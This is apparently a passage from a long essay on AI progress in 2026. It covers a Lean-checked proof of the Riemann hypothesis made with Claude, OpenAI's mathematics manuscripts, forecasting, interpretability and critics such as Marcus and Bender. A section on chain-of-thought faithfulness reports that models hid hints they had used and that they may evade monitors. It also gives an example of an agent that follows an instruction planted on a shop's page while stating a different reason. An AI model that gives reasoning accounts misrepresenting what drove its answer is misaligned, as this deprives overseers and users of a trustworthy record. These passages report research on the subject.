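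Three intervals are too few to predict the fourth, but they do show that a forecast has to specify the test setup. A prediction in March that a model would score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would have come true in September with the provider adapter. In the standard harness, the best score in early December was still 81.2%.

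## Mathematical proofs and whether models think

In February 2026, Claude was among the assistants that told a user to walk to the car wash. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is the strongest evidence so far that language models can solve long and difficult problems, but it has not ended the argument about whether they do so by thinking.

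### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. They become sparser as numbers grow, but irregularly, as Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. Up to a million it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward:

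> |number of primes up to x − estimate| < √x × ln(x) ÷ (8π)

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, in terms of what is now called the zeta function, and nobody could prove it for more than 160 years. It implies a limit on the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. At a million, the limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. A computer could confirm the limit for one number after another without ever proving it for all of them.

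In August 2026, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but produced a different new result as a byproduct. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

In the successful attempt, Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement at length. Its timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November.

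The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, which differentiation can detect. For example, the polynomial (x − 1)² has a double zero at 1, so its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method seemed to have no counterpart for ordinary primes.

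Alpöge's plan was to move from a toy version of the problem, which combined two quite different ideas, to a real setting that resembled it. There they tried a chain of theta lifts, a known way to turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should be √X lifts long, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this proposal alone to astonish mathematicians, counted tens of similar moments, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

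This account comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude, and nobody else can say exactly who thought of what. But it is specific, and it gives Alpöge a large share of the credit. It is also consistent with the failed attempt in August, although Claude may have improved between the two attempts.

### How a computer checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It came to about 17 million lines. By the next day, volunteers had certified it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

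1. **The statement is the right one.** It comes from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

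The first check is needed because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

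The fourth check had become harder to take for granted. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in Lean's own proof checker, and that Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that programming mistakes can't make it accept a contradiction. Lean's official checker had verified that proof, and independent checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, so the result did not rest only on Claude checking its own work.

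Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another full check at the University of Waterloo. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code has no hidden assumptions. On 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, which also passed every check.

Few people understand the proof yet. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it takes from the Lean code or leaves for later. A human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been working on his own proof, and his 940-page draft appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within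 hours. The draft is far easier to read than 17 million lines of Lean, but the Lean proof was the one mathematicians could accept by the following day.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof is a single case with an expert in charge. OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. An internal model produced all 722 manuscripts in the release, which cover 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

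OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. Checking a proof in Lean catches slips like a wrong sign, which a human referee can easily miss.

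About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main result. Xena counts around 38 of 290 theorems for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

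Seven Lean experts concluded after the release that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). It is harder to say how good, because companies choose which successes to announce. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose the problems in advance, taking 68 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem and no human help, and a problem counted only if the system settled it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two problems (3%), and the other four systems settled none.

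That result is consistent with OpenAI's hundreds of papers, which came from a different model working on different problems. A score of 3% isn't low, given that no mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems. But the two figures together suggest that a leading model still usually fails when given an open problem and a modest budget.

### One good forecast and several bad ones

Forecasters predicted AI progress much more accurately on mathematics tests than on famous problems. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the end-of-year score was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%.

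Part of that accuracy was luck, because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, were roughly 30% too low, and those made afterward were about 10% too high. Epoch AI's analyst had considered 75% a reasonable forecast because three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The analyst later decided that these levels were a poor guide to what a model can solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

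On FrontierMath's separate, hardest tier, the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved (henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). OpenAI rounds the score to 98%. The earlier 40.7% score was on easier problems, so the improvement since 2025 is larger than the difference between 40.7% and 97.6% suggests.

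Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to fall this year. It is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI had solved another of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, collected some of the forecasts, and Mowshowitz others:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
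|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
| Will another Millennium Problem fall by the end of 2026? | 10% (superforecasters) | Yes |
| When will someone prove the Riemann hypothesis? | About 2035 (Metaculus, just before the proof) | November 2026 |
| When might an AI-assisted proof come? | 2050 (the mathematician Terence Tao) | November 2026 |

The superforecasters may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance do happen. The Metaculus forecast was worse, though Mowshowitz points out that many people on such sites don't update their forecasts. Forecasters can usually extrapolate a test score, because it averages many problems of varying difficulty and rises in steps, but a proof of one theorem gives them no partial score to track. Claude had made no progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August, and the proof was finished in November.

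People may now be overcorrecting. Within a week of the proof, bettors on a prediction market went from giving a 5% chance to giving over a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Problem, before 2028.

### What a checker changes

Mathematics has moved so fast partly because a proof is easy to check once it is in Lean. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that if the statement is correct, what the proof contains hardly matters, only that it exists. So a model can try over and over and keep whatever passes. If each attempt has a chance q of success and attempts are independent, then:

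> chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Without a checker, someone would have to read 300 plausible proofs to find the three or so that work. An agent can't use this method to get a refund, because the shop would receive all 300 requests.

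A checker also stops mistakes from piling up. Rubinstein's check covered 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on, including those from Mathlib. If each had a 99.999% chance of being right and nothing caught the errors, the chance that all were right would be about one in three million. Lean rejects a faulty step as soon as someone runs the check, so the model can repair that step before building on it. Voting also kept errors from piling up in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, although all the votes can be wrong at once.

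Langley mentions an older project, the verified operating system seL4, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. Such work could always be checked, but checking took too much human labor to be common. Models have removed much of that labor. They haven't done the same for errands, because there is often no way to check the result.

A program could confirm that the agent in the airport example had found the cheapest hotel, even though the shuttle started too late for the flight. This is the same problem as the false Fermat statement. Experts spent years agreeing on Mathlib's definitions, and nobody will put that much work into specifying a hotel booking.

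Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test." Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because few parts of planning a wedding have a definite test.

### From Dallas to Austin

A correct proof shows that a model reached the right result, but not how. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find that out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model without a chain of thought. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it immediately answered "Austin".

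The model might have answered from a stored link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Both methods give the same answer, so a test score can't distinguish them.

The model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret directly. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's calculations using parts called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced how the features influenced one another. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, "capital" activated features for naming a capital city, and together these activated features for saying "Austin".

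A trace like this shows only which features were active, so the researchers tested their effect by changing them. When they suppressed the Texas features and put in California features recorded from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the change. The model was using the state as an intermediate step, and its method for getting from state to capital also worked for other states.

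The traces also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the longer one through Texas. So the model was both recalling a familiar pair and reasoning in the same answer, which is evidence against the view that models must do one or the other.

Two steps of reasoning about American geography are much simpler than a proof in number theory. The second network is only an approximation, and the researchers said that their method gave a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the work shows that a language model at least sometimes gets an answer by combining facts through an intermediate step that nobody wrote down for it. Many people had argued about whether this happens without having evidence.

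### What a chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought can misdescribe its calculation, though it is much easier to read than the model's features are to trace. The same researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to do it.

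The text a reasoning model writes before it answers should be more reliable than an explanation it gives afterward, since the model can use that text to reach its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as usual and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, the models justified the answer as though there had been no hint.

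A good reply to this experiment is that a model can use a hint without writing anything, so leaving the hint out of its text doesn't affect its answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the text is far more revealing when a problem is too hard to solve without it, because the model then has to write down its intermediate results.

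Results from 2026 support the view that models use the reasoning text they write, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The text may still misrepresent the model's reasoning, just as notes can help the person who wrote them but mislead other readers. The text can also be right without guiding the answer, as when GLM-5.1 went along with plans it had recognized as impossible.

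None of this matters much for proofs. OpenAI released only ten summaries of its model's reasoning with the 722 manuscripts, but a mathematician can judge the proofs without them. When an agent runs an errand, its stated reasoning may be the user's only record. If the agent says it chose a shop for the price when it was actually following an instruction on the shop's page, the stated reason will still look sensible.

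### Kambhampati and the outside checker

Critics of language models disagree more than people assume. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is mainly concerned with whether models have a method that works on new problems, and in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) he said they don't. He thinks a model does approximate retrieval, which means it produces something similar to what it has seen without checking whether the result is right.

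His best evidence is a disguised version of Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also used. Kambhampati's group replaced the ordinary verbs with unrelated ones, so that picking up a block became "attack", but kept the rules the same. Renaming the actions makes no difference to a planning program. In the group's 2024 tests, the best plain language model solved over 60% of the ordinary puzzles, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones.

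Kambhampati still saw a use for models, and proposed pairing one with a reliable outside checker that rejects bad plans and sends back the errors until a plan passes. He deserves credit for this proposal, which is close to how people now use models with Lean.

But a checker can only reject ideas, so it couldn't have suggested √X as the length of Alpöge's chain, and it can't help if the model never produces the right idea. Kambhampati's disguised puzzle has also become weaker evidence. His own group reported that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The gap shows that the wording still mattered a lot, but 52.8% is far too high for a system that only retrieves similar text.

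Kambhampati has since argued that training on checked answers gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model. He may well be right, but he concedes a good deal, because a model that has absorbed enough of those verdicts can solve new problems of that kind without a checker. Over half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code, and a sign error invalidated three of them. Mathematicians haven't finished reading the rest, so that number could rise.

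### LeCun and the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects that language models lack a model of the world. A person can imagine what will happen if they pull the bottom box out of a stack. LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text learns only how people describe such events. He has proposed systems that learn from video and predict the consequences of actions, and he left Meta to start a company that builds them.

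In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Later models had no difficulty with such questions. LeCun had also argued that small errors must eventually ruin any long answer, which overlooks a model's ability to fix its mistakes.

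His broader concern has held up better than his examples. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy to about 67%. The model had learned too little about the streets to handle detours reliably. The car-wash questions, where a short distance led models to overlook the car, look like the same kind of fault.

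The Riemann proof is little evidence of whether models can handle everyday tasks. Number theory doesn't involve physical things like tables or traffic, and Lean supplies every rule the proof uses. A model could be excellent at proofs and still book a connection too short for someone traveling with two small children.

### Bender and the octopus

The last of the three questions is whether a model understands anything. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as the speaker's intentions.

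Bender and Koller give the example of an octopus that taps an undersea cable that two people, stranded on separate islands, use to send each other messages. The octopus is extremely good at finding patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and imitates one of the people. It can manage small talk. Then the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

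This has failed as a prediction about behavior, because a present-day chatbot would give the stranded person sensible advice about bears. Bender could answer that the chatbot is repeating the advice of people who have met bears, and that the meaning comes from them and from the reader. That reply is consistent, but it means no test of performance could count against the argument. If the octopus gives good advice about every danger on the island, the person has no practical reason to care whether it understands.

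One response is that some meaning comes from how words relate to each other. "Prime" gets much of its meaning from its connections with "divisible" and "number", and text contains many such connections. Many models now also train on images and the results of running code, so the argument about text alone no longer applies to them.

Bender and three co-authors later called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words. Torres lists a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis." A formal proof is especially weak evidence against Bender's view, because Lean checks only the proof's form, without understanding it. Alpöge's story challenges her view more, because Claude picked out a promising idea long before there was a formal proof to check. She can still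 deny that this was understanding. It is hard to say what observation would change her mind, or the minds of her critics.

### Marcus after the proof

Gary Marcus responded two days after the announcement in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that people have misread it.

Marcus's underlying objection is decades old and concerns general methods. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it produces 1110, because it has learned that the last digit is always 0. A person would have worked out the rule "copy the input". He believes today's models still generalize in this unreliable way, so they do well near their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. He would add symbolic software,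 which applies explicit rules.

He makes several points about the proof:

- Alpöge guided the work for months, and current AI couldn't have done it alone.
- Claude depended on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people built over years.
- Checking of this kind is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else, as Marcus had predicted in 2024.

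The August failure supports the first of these, though OpenAI's single-prompt results make it risky to assume that the next such proof will need someone like Alpöge. His point about checking is the strongest, and it matches what has happened with errands. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that the proof doesn't help anyone "correctly figure out a corporate tax return", which is close to the task Patel chose for his forecast.

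Other parts of the post are weaker. Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge's statement describes several new ideas, one of them as shocking. He also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, but the 76,000-line version appeared three days later.

He also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive feat of brute force that didn't lead to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software, read contracts and fill in forms, with varying success. Even so, the proof may lead to little else if the skills behind it turn out to help only where a program can check the result. Marcus's view predicts this, which makes it easier to test than Bender's. His view will be wrong if agents become dependable at messy errands without symbolic software to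 check them.

### Human-level intelligence, by one definition

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and related fields at the University of California San Diego, have defended the opposite position. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, nine months before the Riemann proof, they argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues say that, across a wide range of subjects, language models now meet the standard people use to judge each other's intelligence. People judge a colleague by whether the colleague can hold a conversation, solve problems in several fields and learn new ones, not by examining the colleague's brain. In one version of Turing's test, which Bergen helped run, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

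They then reject conditions they think critics have wrongly added. General intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It also doesn't require a body or a humanlike way of working. They answer LeCun's objection by arguing that having a model of the world only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different. A language model can predict that a glass dropped on a tile floor will probably break and a pillow won't.

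This is a reasonable argument about how to use a word, and it applies the same standard to people and machines. It is stronger now because models have since proved harder results. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks November will be seen as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the hardest mental work they do.

The best reply to Chen and colleagues is that models still fail at many easy tasks. Two months after the *Nature* comment, the best model on ClawBench completed a third of ordinary errands on real websites, though some of the failures were the sites' fault. People who know far less than these models can order a cleanser online. They also get better at a job over a month, which current agents still don't reliably do. Someone who thinks this kind of learning is essential to intelligence can accept every test result that Chen and colleagues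 cite and still reject their conclusion.

They could answer, correctly, that a brilliant person may also be hopeless at paperwork, but most people would then give the paperwork to somebody else. The *Nature* comment makes no particular prediction about whether an agent will get a refund, and was never meant to. A user who accepts its conclusion should still check the bank statement to confirm that the refund arrived.
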